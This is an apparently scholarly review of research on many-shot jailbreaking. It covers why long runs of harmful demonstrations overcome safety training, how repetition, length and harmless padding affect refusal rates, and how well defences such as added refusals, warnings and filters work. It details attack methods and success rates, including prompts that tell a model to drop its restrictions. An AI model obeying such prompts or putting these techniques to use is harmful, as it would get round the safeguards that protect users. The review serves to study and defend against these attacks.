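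Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its instruction training. The training lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviour, but the probability still rose to a high level as demonstrations were added. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding on a model from another company. However, in small models that Arora and colleagues trained on artificial data, enough further training stopped examples from bringing back an unwanted behaviour, though larger models needed more of it. Arora and colleagues suggest that real models may remain vulnerable because developers use too little computation on this further training compared with pretraining.

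Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that models with long context windows are vulnerable without a specific remedy, and that its own remedy neutralised attacks with as many as 256 demonstrations. Yet Arora and colleagues found that demonstrations could jailbreak Llama 3.1 8B, a model from the same generation, and so did Ackerman and Panickssery. The three groups used different tests, so Meta's remedy may work better on the prompts it was designed for than on others.

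Models that reason at length before answering appear harder to attack in this way. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried many-shot prompts on two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The attack succeeded on less than 5% of harmful requests. Rephrasing the requests raised this to as much as 25%, but many of the rephrased requests were ambiguous enough that answering them might not have broken any rule. More reasoning did not clearly help in those cases.

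The benefit of reasoning was clearer in arithmetic, where the demonstrations were designed to make the model give a particular wrong answer. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. OpenAI hadn't trained the models to resist this attack, but the prompts included an instruction to ignore the passage containing the demonstrations, and each problem had one correct answer. A model deciding whether to refuse a request usually has neither such an instruction nor a single correct answer to work out.

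Evidence on more recent models is thinner. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) tested short prompts with only a few examples, using just five harmful requests. It reports success in about 14% to 15% of attempts on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but at most about 4% on GPT-5 series models. For models that process images as well as text, *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the success rate from the number of harmful demonstrations, their share of all demonstrations, the number of harm categories they cover and other factors. The curve's predictions were accurate for combinations not used to fit it. Neither study measures a power-law slope for a leading commercial model.

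## 2022 to 2026: Why many examples can outweigh training

Researchers have offered three explanations for why a long series of bad examples can overcome safety training. In the Bayesian account, each example is evidence about what kind of assistant is speaking, and enough evidence outweighs what training made likely. In the copying account, attention heads look up earlier answers and continue their pattern. In the implicit fine-tuning account, the examples shift the model's hidden states in the way that training on them would. More than one of these can be true, because the Bayesian account describes what a model computes and the other two describe how it might compute it. Their predictions differ most clearly for prompts that repeat the same example many times.

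### Examples as evidence

Pretraining text comes from many kinds of writers, so a model predicts better if it can infer from the start of a text what sort of text will follow. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022 that in-context learning is Bayesian inference of this kind. According to Arora and colleagues, Xie's group trained small models on artificial text from a mixture of random generators, and the models could then learn from examples in the prompt. Wolf and colleagues' theorem about prompts that trigger unwanted behaviour similarly treats a model as a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved components, and a prompt shifts the balance between them.

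Bayes' rule updates the odds of a hypothesis by multiplying them by how many times more likely the evidence is under that hypothesis than under its rival. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and log-odds of −10 mean about 1 in 22,000.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, apply this to traits such as narcissism. They write the log-odds that a model shows trait $c$ after a prompt $x$ as

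$$\log o(c \mid x) = a \cdot m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

- $b$ is the prior log-odds, which training sets.
- $N$ is the number of examples, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ determine how quickly their evidence adds up.
- $a \cdot m$ is the effect of activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to the model's hidden states to push it towards a behaviour. $m$ is the size of the push and $a$ is the model's sensitivity to it. For an ordinary prompt, $m$ is zero.

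Suppose that $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, so that the evidence grows as the square root of the number of examples. The table compares a model with prior log-odds of −10 and one with prior log-odds of −20:

| Examples | Log-odds (prior −10) | Probability | Log-odds (prior −20) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0.005% | −20 | 0.0000002% |
| 25 | −5 | 0.7% | −15 | 0.00003% |
| 64 | −2 | 12% | −12 | 0.0006% |
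| 100 | 0 | 50% | −10 | 0.005% |
| 144 | 2 | 88% | −8 | 0.03% |
| 324 | 8 | 99.97% | −2 | 12% |
| 400 | 10 | 99.995% | 0 | 50% |

The model with the stronger prior starts out about 22,000 times less likely to show the trait, but an attacker needs only four times as many examples to raise the probability to 50%. If each example added the same amount of evidence, twice as many would be enough.

The formula also predicts a sudden switch. The log-odds rise smoothly, but the probability hardly moves until the log-odds are close to zero. With prior log-odds of −10, it takes 61 examples to reach a probability of 10% and 149 to reach 90%.

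### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on the open models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used yes-or-no questions about five traits, including psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. They put up to 128 example answers that matched the trait in each prompt and steered the models at different strengths. They then fitted the four constants to part of the data and used the formula to predict the rest. For Llama, the predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the trait more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

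The effects of steering and examples added together, as the formula predicts. In the worked example, steering that adds 5 to the starting log-odds would raise them from −10 to −5 and reduce the number of examples needed from 100 to 25. The effects added this way only when steering was moderate. With very strong steering, the models' answers fell back to chance. In a separate test, the much larger Llama 3.1 70B adopted the traits after only a few examples.

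These correlations are weaker evidence for the theory than they seem. The researchers left some steering strengths out of the fitting, but not the longest prompts, so the formula mostly had to fill gaps in a smooth pattern. The diminishing returns come from $\alpha$, not from Bayes' rule. In the researchers' basic version, every example adds the same amount of evidence, and they introduced $\alpha$ because earlier studies had found power laws.

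The formula and the power law also differ for long prompts. Under the formula, once the trait is likely, the negative log-likelihood shrinks roughly exponentially as evidence accumulates, faster than under any power law. Tests with many more examples could show which is right.

In a harder test, Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial data, fitted four formulas to the first 5% of each curve, and used them to predict the remaining 95%. Their own Bayesian formula, in which every example adds the same amount of evidence, had the smallest error, 0.049 compared with 0.062 for the power law. Because no formula was clearly best on real models, Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

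The Bayesian account offers a reason why Claude's training raised the intercept of the power law but not its slope. Training that changes only the prior makes the behaviour less likely at the start but doesn't change how strongly each example counts as evidence for it.

Training could in principle also change how strongly the examples influence the model. In Arora and colleagues' small models, a little supervised fine-tuning changed the prior much more than what the model had learned about each task. Preference optimisation changed more of that knowledge, but also made the model worse at predicting the kind of text the training was supposed to favour.

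### Copying earlier answers

Induction heads can continue a pattern without any hypothesis about who is speaking. In an appendix to the many-shot study, Anil and colleagues describe a simplified model in which a similar mechanism handles whole examples:

1. Early layers gather the information about each example into its last token.
2. In a middle layer, one attention head attends equally to all of these last tokens and passes on the average of their values.
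3. Later layers combine this average with the final question to produce an answer.

If $v_i$ is the value that the head takes from example $i$, its output after $n$ examples is

$$h_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i.$$

With only a few examples, this average depends heavily on which ones the prompt includes. It becomes steadier as examples accumulate, and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If the rate is 8 percentage points from its limit after 10 examples, it will be about 4 points away after 20 and 2 points away after 40.

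The appendix describes a second mechanism that produces the same curve. The head gives some of its attention to the beginning-of-sequence token, which carries no information about the task. Each further example reduces that share, so the examples account for more of the head's output.

Both mechanisms produce a power law, but the exponent is normally 1 for every task and model. Neither explains why the larger Claude 2.0 models tended to have steeper slopes.

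### False induction heads

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) provides better evidence that copying happens in real models. It tested models on classification tasks with consistently mislabeled examples, for instance with "positive" and "negative" swapped. After 40 such examples, the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points lower than after 40 correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the particular wrong label that matched the pattern in the examples, so it was following them rather than guessing at random.

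The researchers then converted the hidden states at each layer into a provisional answer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and wrong examples. The two diverged around layers 13 and 14, and from there on the wrong examples dragged accuracy down. Switching off parts of the model after layer 16 had these effects on average accuracy:

| Part switched off after layer 16 | Accuracy with wrong examples | Accuracy with correct examples |
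|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Feed-forward networks | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Most of the harm therefore came from attention heads in the later layers. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier items in the same class and make those labels more likely. They called these false induction heads. In one toy task, the examples labelled vegetables as sports. When the model reached "beet", one such head attended to the "sport" labels that followed "tomato", "garlic" and "kale".

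Removing the five strongest of these heads, about 1% of the total, reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with wrong ones by an average of 38.9% across 14 datasets. Removing five random heads barely reduced it. The researchers chose the five heads using only the toy task, which was not among the 14 datasets, so the same heads evidently contribute to many tasks.

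False induction heads match items by meaning rather than by identical tokens. Many-shot jailbreaking requires similar matching, because its harmful questions and answers all differ. But while a head can copy a one-word label from the prompt, the harmful answer to a new question isn't there to copy. The head could copy at most something more general, such as a tendency to comply.

The five heads also left about 60% of the gap unexplained. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) has since identified two more groups of heads that take part in processing false examples. Halawi and colleagues studied only classification, so their results don't establish that such heads can overcome a refusal.

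### Fine-tuning without changing the weights

In May 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* that a prompt full of harmful examples acts like temporary fine-tuning on them. Their argument starts from the algebra of multiplying an input by a weight. If the input is 3 and the weight is 2, the output is 6. If the examples change the input to 4, the output becomes 8. With the original input, a weight of about 2.67 would have given the same output. The examples therefore have the same effect as a change in the weight, although the weight is still 2.

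In a Transformer, earlier tokens change the vector that attention passes to a feed-forward network. This change is equivalent to adding a simple matrix to the network's weights for the duration of the prompt. That is true of any text, even a recipe, so the equivalence alone doesn't show that harmful examples have the same effect as harmful training.

To make that connection, Chen and colleagues use an approximation for how the examples shift the hidden state $Z$ of a harmful request $x$:

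$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta Z(x)\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i.$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer in example $i$, and $\eta$ is the step size. The term for example $i$ in the sum is the shift that one small training step on that example would cause.

This derivation defines the shifted hidden state as the result of a training step, so it assumes the equivalence it is supposed to prove. It also divides the sum by $N$, so if all the examples push in a similar direction, their average push is about the same for 4 examples as for 400. The formula therefore doesn't explain why longer attacks work better, unless $\eta$ also grows with the number of examples.

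Chen and colleagues first ran separate harmful and harmless prompts through Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and plotted the hidden states in two dimensions, where the two kinds of prompt occupied different regions. They then placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and plotted the hidden state of the last token. With one example, this state was still in the harmful region, where the models refuse. It moved towards the harmless region with each increase in the number of examples, and with 16 it lay entirely on the harmless side.

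The same paper uses this idea to design SafeEnd, a defence that adds one example of a refusal to the prompt. The drift is compatible with all three accounts, because accumulating evidence or attention heads that copy a tendency to comply could also move the hidden state in a steady direction. To distinguish the fine-tuning account from the other two, researchers would need to fine-tune a model on the same examples and check that its hidden states shift in the same direction and by a similar amount.

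### A forecast from the conversation so far

Another account based on hidden states made the news in October 2026, when Townsend, in *Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Are at Risk of Turning Bad*, reported on work by researchers at George Washington University. The formula comes from Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*. They average the hidden states of the conversation so far into a vector $C$. They do the same for a few sample phrases of desirable content, $B$, and undesirable content, $D$. The sign of

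$$C \cdot (D - B)$$

gives the forecast. If it is positive, the next output should be undesirable straight away. If it is negative, a longer formula estimates how much desirable text will come first, or whether the model will stay on the desirable side.

Across seven models and three loaded questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the method correctly predicted in 19 of 21 cases whether undesirable output would come immediately or later. The models were old, had no safety training, and had at most 12 billion parameters.

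Johnson and Huo also studied accumulated context in real conversations, using 207,443 chatbot messages to 19 people who had reported psychological harm. The larger the share of undesirable content earlier in a conversation, the more likely the next message was to be undesirable (odds ratio 4.7). The length of the conversation had no clear effect. This part of the study used message labels rather than hidden states, so it tests whether bad content carries forward but not the formula itself. The result is also a correlation, and a conversation may stay harmful because the user keeps returning to the same subject, regardless of what happens inside the model.

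### What exact copies should do

Suppose one prompt contains 100 different harmful examples, another contains a single harmful example pasted 100 times, and both end with the same new request. The accounts differ on the second prompt.

A careful reasoner would count an example and its copies as one piece of evidence. Suppose an answer is three times as likely to come from an assistant with a harmful trait as from one without it. Two separate answers of this kind multiply the odds of the harmful trait by nine. If the second is a pasted copy of the first, the odds only triple, because the copy would be there whichever assistant wrote the original. In the earlier calculation, 100 different examples raise the log-odds from −10 to 0, a probability of 50%. A reasoner who noticed the copying would count 100 copies as one example, which gives log-odds of −9 and a probability of about 0.01%.

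A copying circuit makes no such allowance. Each copy gives it another place to attend to, and the self-reinforcement experiments found that even random sentences become more probable as copies accumulate. The predictions for the new request are roughly as follows:

| Account | Expected effect of 100 copies |
|---|---|
| Bayesian, allowing for copying | About the same as one example |
| Bayesian, counting every example as new | About the same as 100 different examples |
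| Copying heads | Grows with the number of copies, especially if the new request resembles the copied one |
| Implicit fine-tuning | Grows at first, but may carry over poorly to other requests, like repeated training on one example |

The second row matters because the published Bayesian formulas don't account for whether examples are copies. Bigelow and colleagues' formula depends only on the number of examples, and Arora and colleagues derive theirs by treating all the examples as identical and giving each its full weight. If copies worked as well as different examples, that would be evidence against a model that accounts for copying, but not against these formulas.

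The simplified models by Anil and colleagues differ on whether repeating the same example increases its effect. Averaging gives copies no extra effect, because the average of 100 identical values is the same as any one of them. Under dilution, however, each added copy reduces the share of attention that goes to the beginning-of-sequence token. If that token scores 5 points higher than each copy, it takes 99% of the head's attention when there is one copy, 60% when there are 100 and 13% when there are 1,000. Copies could therefore make an attack stronger even though they add no information.

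The final request must differ from the copied one for the test to work. If they matched, every account would predict the copied answer, since a passage that has appeared 100 times in a text will probably appear again. A fair test also needs a prompt of the same length with harmless content, to rule out an effect of length alone.

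## 2025 and 2026: Whether content, repetition or length does the work

Unlike an ordinary prompt, a prompt with hundreds of harmful examples contains harmful answers, repeats a pattern and is very long. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (May 2025), Kim, Lee and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these factors. They filled the context windows of six Llama and Qwen models with different kinds of text, up to about 128,000 tokens, and ended every prompt with one of the same 50 harmful requests.

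The text consisted of varied harmful examples, varied harmless examples, a single repeated example, ordinary essays, or meaningless Latin-like filler. The researchers chose clearly harmful requests that models refused when no examples came first, so success rates started low by design. GPT-4o judged the responses mainly by whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, so a response could count as a success without being a usable harmful answer.

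### The case for length

Kim and colleagues conclude that length matters most. Their best evidence comes from a test that varied the length of the examples but kept the number at 128. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 4% of the requests after harmful examples of about 250 tokens each, and 92% after examples about four times as long, which filled the window. Llama 3.1 70B went from 4% to 88% in the same comparison. But longer examples also contain more harmful text, so the test doesn't completely isolate the effect of length.

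The increase came abruptly, at the end of the context window. With the shorter examples, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 7% of the requests when the examples filled half the window and 87% when they filled all of it. Something may change near the limit of what these models can process, but the researchers did not examine the models' internals to find out what.

The results for full windows fit the conclusion less well:

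| Text filling the window | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied harmful examples | 87% | 4% | 0% | 85% |
| One harmful example, repeated | 4% | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| Varied harmless examples | 71% | 3% | 2% | 33% |
| One harmless example, repeated | 8% | 1% | 1% | 85% |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 10% | 3% | 4% | 76% |
| Essays | 68% | 9% | 0% | 15% |

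For two of the four models, the content made a difference of 70 percentage points or more, so length alone did not decide the outcome. For the other two, which resisted everything, the numbers in each column are roughly the same.

### The instruction that the abstract omits

Every prompt behind these figures also opened with an instruction telling the model to drop its restrictions, which the study's abstract doesn't mention. A more aggressive instruction that the researchers also tried made Qwen 2.5 7B answer 97% of the requests without any examples.

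The researchers repeated one experiment, the one with varied harmful examples, using an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant. The models then largely resisted until the window was nearly full:

| Model | Half the window | Full window |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.5% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4% | 78% |

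So the jump at full length doesn't depend on the hostile instruction, at least in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, but the other findings might. With the hostile instruction, several models were also vulnerable after only one to four examples, then became less so as the prompt grew. This early weakness almost disappeared with the ordinary instruction. The study gives no results for repeated examples, harmless examples or filler with the ordinary instruction, so its claim that such text can defeat safety training is based on prompts that also told the model to misbehave.

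### One example, many times

In prompts of medium length, repeating one example often led the Llama models to answer more requests than varied examples did. Llama 3.1 8B answered none of the requests after 32 varied harmful examples, but 33% after 32 copies of one. The figures for Llama 3.1 70B were 2% and 21%. Results varied widely between runs, probably because each run repeated a different example.

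Copies of a harmless example worked even better, at 36% for the 8B model and 68% for the 70B model. None of the accounts of in-context learning predicted this for exact copies. A harmless example is no evidence of a harmful assistant, and it contains no harmful answer for an attention head to copy. The accounts also don't explain why the effect of repetition faded at high numbers of copies. Llama 3.1 8B answered 2% of the requests after one copy of a harmful example, 33% after 32 copies and less than 1% after 512. Kim and colleagues suggest that models pick up a general tendency to respond, whatever the examples contain.

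Repetition worked less well in other models. On Qwen 2.5 7B with a full context window, copies of one harmful example were far less effective than varied examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro, tested with its content filters off, answered 14% of the requests with no examples and 31% after 512 varied harmful examples. After 512 copies of one harmful example, it answered less than 1%, refusing more often than it did with no examples.

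Llama's training may explain why it behaves differently. Before its instruction training, Llama 3.1 8B was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless ones, as one would expect. Afterwards, it was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta has said it trained this generation of models to resist many-shot attacks, and training against series of harmful examples might leave a model less prepared for other long prompts. The study didn't test this explanation.

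The two measures of success gave different results on Llama 3.1 8B. As the researchers added harmful examples, the negative log-likelihood of harmful responses fell steadily, but the attack success rate stayed close to zero for most prompt lengths.

### Mixing harmless and harmful examples

A harmful demonstration teaches two things at once: that the assistant does what the user asks, and that it does so even when the request is harmful. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, separated the two by mixing harmful demonstrations with harmless ones, in which the assistant helpfully answers an ordinary question. They compared three hypotheses:

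- **Total count.** The model learns only that the assistant complies, so 10 harmless and 10 harmful examples have the same effect as 20 harmful ones.
- **Harmful count.** Only the harmful examples matter. The model already answers harmless questions, so seeing more of them tells it nothing new.
- **Joint count.** Both kinds matter. Harmless examples could increase harmful compliance by making the model more cooperative, or reduce it by reinforcing the picture of a well-behaved assistant.

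The study tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B, Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on 1,404 harmful requests from three public collections. The examples appeared as earlier turns in the conversation. A separate model classified each response as a refusal or not. With no examples, the share of requests the models failed to refuse ranged from 10.3% (GPT-OSS) to 33.8% (Llama).

The first experiment varied the share of examples that were harmful while keeping the total number fixed, at values from 4 to 128. Under the total-count hypothesis, the share should not have affected compliance. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance generally rose with the harmful share. GPT-OSS barely responded to the examples, though the difference was still statistically significant with 128 of them.

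To rule out topic or style as the explanation, Dai and Patel repeated the test with harmless questions that sound dangerous, and with harmful requests that a model had rewritten to be harmless. The trends were the same, so the three susceptible models were evidently responding to whether the request in an example was harmful.

### How much harmless examples change the odds

The second experiment kept the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. Dai and Patel then fitted a regression for the probability $P$ that a model complies with a harmful request:

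$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b + 1).$$

$N_h$ is the number of harmful examples and $N_b$ the number of harmless ones. The coefficient $\beta_2$ distinguishes the remaining hypotheses. If $\beta_2$ is zero, only harmful examples affect harmful compliance. Harmless examples reduce harmful compliance if $\beta_2$ is negative and increase it if $\beta_2$ is positive.

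With natural logarithms, adding 31 harmless examples to a prompt that had none multiplies the odds of compliance by $32^{\beta_2}$:

| Model | $\beta_2$ | Odds of harmful compliance after 31 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.201 | × 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.178 | × 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | × 1.12 |

For Gemma, this means a 50% chance of compliance would fall to about 33%. In a prompt with 48 harmless and 16 harmful examples, Llama complied about 10 percentage points less often than with no examples. Enough harmless examples can therefore more than cancel out a small number of harmful ones.

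The small increase for GPT-OSS is less certain. The regression treats about 42,000 responses as independent, but they come from the same 1,404 requests, each used about 30 times. This overstates the certainty of the results, which hardly matters for Gemma and Llama but could matter for an effect as small as GPT-OSS's.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* offers a Bayesian explanation for the decrease in Gemma and Llama. Its derivation, which is for models that process both images and text, treats harmless examples as evidence against a harmful mode of behaviour. Similar harmful examples are partly redundant, so each adds less evidence than a new kind of example would. By the same logic, exact copies should add the least, which fits the results for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemini but not those for Llama.

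### Later examples count more

Dai and Patel also varied the order of the examples in prompts with 32 harmless and 32 harmful ones. Compliance was highest when the harmful examples came last, just before the request, and lowest, at nearly the same level, when they came first or in the middle. Putting them last rather than first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. The order made almost no difference for GPT-OSS.

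The published Bayesian formulas don't include the order of examples, so they can't account for this. They would need to give recent examples more weight.

The order effect doesn't explain why harmless examples reduced compliance in the regression. In those prompts the harmful examples always came last, so no harmless examples came between them and the request.

### The effect of preference optimisation

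OLMo's developers publish versions of the model from different stages of its training, which let Dai and Patel trace how its response to harmless examples changed. After supervised fine-tuning, harmless examples increased compliance with harmful requests ($\beta_2$ = +0.092, or odds 1.38 times as high after 31 examples). After preference optimisation, this effect was no longer significant ($\beta_2$ = −0.011), and it did not return after reinforcement learning.

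A model could learn from the good responses in supervised fine-tuning to be cooperative in general, with refusal as an exception that a cooperative context weakens. Preference optimisation contrasts good responses with worse ones, which may teach the model to treat harmful requests separately. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the comparison covers only one model and its developers changed the training data along with the method. The new data may have caused the difference.

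In another test, Dai and Patel began every example response with the label "Answer:". Llama copied the label in 86.9% of its refusals, while Gemma almost never used it when refusing. Llama's ability to copy the format of earlier answers without copying their compliance suggests that the two kinds of copying are at least partly separate processes.

### Why the two studies disagree about harmless examples

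Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, with opposite results. Kim and colleagues found that harmless examples were at least as effective as harmful ones in weakening its refusals, whereas Dai and Patel found that they strengthened them. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Kim and colleagues | Dai and Patel |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to misbehave | Yes, in the tests of harmless examples | None described |
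| Harmful requests | 50, chosen because models refused them | 1,404, not selected in this way |
| Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with no examples | 2% | 33.8% |
| How harmless examples entered the prompt | Mostly in place of harmful ones | In place of harmful ones, or added to a fixed number of them |
| Longest prompts | About 128,000 tokens | 128 examples of up to 2,000 characters, perhaps 64,000 tokens at most |

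The instruction is probably the most important difference, because without a hostile instruction, a series of harmless answers is just a normal conversation. A prompt that tells a model to drop its restrictions and then shows it harmful answers looks like an attack. If the answers are harmless, the prompt looks less suspicious, and each answer shows the assistant carrying on normally under the instruction.

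The first study could hardly have detected a protective effect in Llama 3.1 8B, because the model initially complied with only 2% of the requests and had almost no room to become safer. Prompt length can't explain the disagreement about this model, because it was most vulnerable to harmless examples in short and medium prompts.

Dai and Patel's result is more relevant to ordinary use, because most conversations don't begin with an instruction to misbehave. But their prompts were too short to show whether harmless text becomes a risk near the end of a 128,000-token window. Kim and colleagues also found no consistent advantage in varying the topics of harmful examples, contrary to the 2024 finding that variety makes them more effective. They suggest that the difference may come from their use of public examples instead of newly generated ones.

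### Long prompts without harmful examples

*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, November 2025) reported that long, harmless context can weaken refusals in some models. Length doesn't always have this effect. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested models as agents, which use software tools for multi-step tasks, and padded the prompts with up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell sharply from about 80%, though the paper says in one place that it fell to about 10% and in another that it fell by half.

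Grok refused less often in these tests, but it did not become more dangerous. With 200,000 tokens of padding, its score on harmless tasks fell to zero, so it could no longer do the harmful ones either. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from about 80% to 40%. The researchers suspect that some of the extra refusals had nothing to do with safety training. A model that has lost track of its task may decline to continue, and a judge may count that as a refusal.

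Length also has two effects that are easy to confuse. A longer prompt is harder to process, and any single passage makes up a smaller share of it. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, separated these effects in classifiers that check text for harmful content. They placed an unsafe passage in harmless text, and for comparison filled the same length with copies of the unsafe passage alone. As the texts grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the average share of unsafe texts that the classifiers caught changed as follows:

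| Text around the unsafe passage | Caught at 250 words | Caught at 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless articles | 76% | 25% |
| Copies of the unsafe passage | 85% | 68% |

Most of the loss therefore came from dilution. In the six classifiers the researchers examined more closely, attention to the unsafe passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level as the harmless text grew. When they strengthened that attention in selected heads, the classifiers caught more unsafe texts, which supports the idea that lost attention caused the misses. In studies of long prompts, an apparent effect of length may therefore largely come from harmless text drawing attention away from the part that matters. But these classifiers only label text, so the result doesn't show that dilution weakens a chatbot's refusals.

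### A second copy of the prompt can help

Repetition can also make a model more accurate. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, December 2025) tested the effect of sending the whole prompt twice in one message. The researchers told seven commercial and open models to answer ten sets of questions without reasoning first. Repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of the 70 pairs of model and question set, and significantly reduced it in none.

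Their threshold for significance was lenient, but chance would have produced only three or four improvements and about as many losses. Two of the ten sets were tasks the researchers had designed to show the benefit, and every model gained strongly on both. Even if all 14 of those pairs count among the 47, repetition helped in 33 of the other 56.

The causal mask explains why a second copy is useful. In one of the two special tasks, the prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. The mask prevents the model from using the question when it computes the hidden states of the names. In the second copy, the names come after the first copy of the question, so their hidden states can include information relevant to it, which the model can use when it answers. On this task, repetition raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21% to 97%.

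When a prompt of $n$ tokens is repeated, the $i$th token of the first copy can attend to $i$ tokens, counting itself, while the $i$th token of the second copy can attend to $n + i$, including the whole first copy.

Two further results support this explanation. Repetition improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions more when the answer options came before the question, so that the model first read the options without having seen the question. Accuracy did not improve when Leviathan and colleagues padded the prompt with full stops to the length of the repeated prompt, so the extra length did not cause the gains.

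The benefit mostly disappears if the model reasons before it answers. In 28 tests with reasoning, repetition helped in five, hurt in one and made no significant difference in the rest. Reasoning often begins by restating the question, which already produces a second copy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay Before You Reply*, found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 32B, where repetition added 3.1 percentage points to direct answers but only 0.7 when the model was allowed to reason.

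Repeating prompts that combined an image with a question also raised the average score of each of the 12 models tested, by between 0.1 and 1.7 points. In two of three models, even a blank image between two copies of the question improved scores on reasoning tasks. The added tokens seem to give these models more space to store and process information, which may be part of why a second copy helps.

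Doubling a prompt repeats the instruction along with everything else, so each part keeps roughly its original share of the model's attention. Adding a thousand copies of one word takes attention away from the instruction.

However, even a helpful passage can do harm when repeated many times. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a model mathematics problems, each preceded by a worked solution to a reworded version of the same problem. One copy of the solution greatly improved accuracy, and a few more improved it further. With many copies, accuracy fell below its level without the solution.

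The researchers conclude that length alone is enough to cause this decline, because every added token came from an ideal example. But each added copy also strengthened the cue to continue the example instead of solving the new problem. In a related test with three long examples, 64% of the model's answers wrongly matched the answer to one of the examples, compared with 15% when the examples were shorter. Padding the prompt with unrelated worked problems also eventually lowered accuracy, but a model can answer one of those problems by mistake too. Neither kind of padding separates the effect of length from the model's tendency to continue or answer the examples.

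## 2024 to 2026: Defences and what they achieve

Sending a prompt twice can improve a model's answers, so a filter that blocks repeated text can block useful prompts even when it works as intended. Such a filter, like the one OpenAI added to ChatGPT, also leaves the underlying weakness in place, because it checks the prompt's wording without changing the model.

A filter of this kind also misses most many-shot prompts, because their wording varies. Chen and colleagues, who designed the SafeEnd defence, compared it with a perplexity filter, which rejects the prompts a model finds most improbable. The perplexity filter cut the success rate of many-shot attacks only from 63.5% to 56.5% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 39.5% to 35.5% on Qwen 2.5 7B, and it added about 0.9 seconds to each request. The small reduction is unsurprising, because many-shot prompts consist of fluent questions and answers. The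 filter is no better suited to repeated words, since self-reinforcement makes each further copy more probable.

### Warnings and refusals added to the prompt

In 2024, Anil and colleagues tested two ways of changing a many-shot prompt before Claude 2.0 received it. One, in-context defence, puts demonstrations of refusals in front of the prompt. Adding 20 harmful questions paired with Claude's own refusals reduced the success rate of an attack with 205 harmful demonstrations only from 61% to 54%. They considered it impractical to keep adding refusals as attacks grew longer.

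The second defence, cautionary warnings, cut the rate to 2%. It adds a paragraph before the prompt telling the model that the question may be a trick or harmless, and that it should judge the intent before answering. It also adds a sentence at the end reminding the model to reply only if this doesn't conflict with its principles.

The paper's main text attributes these rates to requests about deception, but the appendix describes 256 questions from all the harm categories. The appendix is probably right, because the undefended rate of 61% is close to the average of the four categories in the main experiment (about 59%) and well below the 73% for deception alone.

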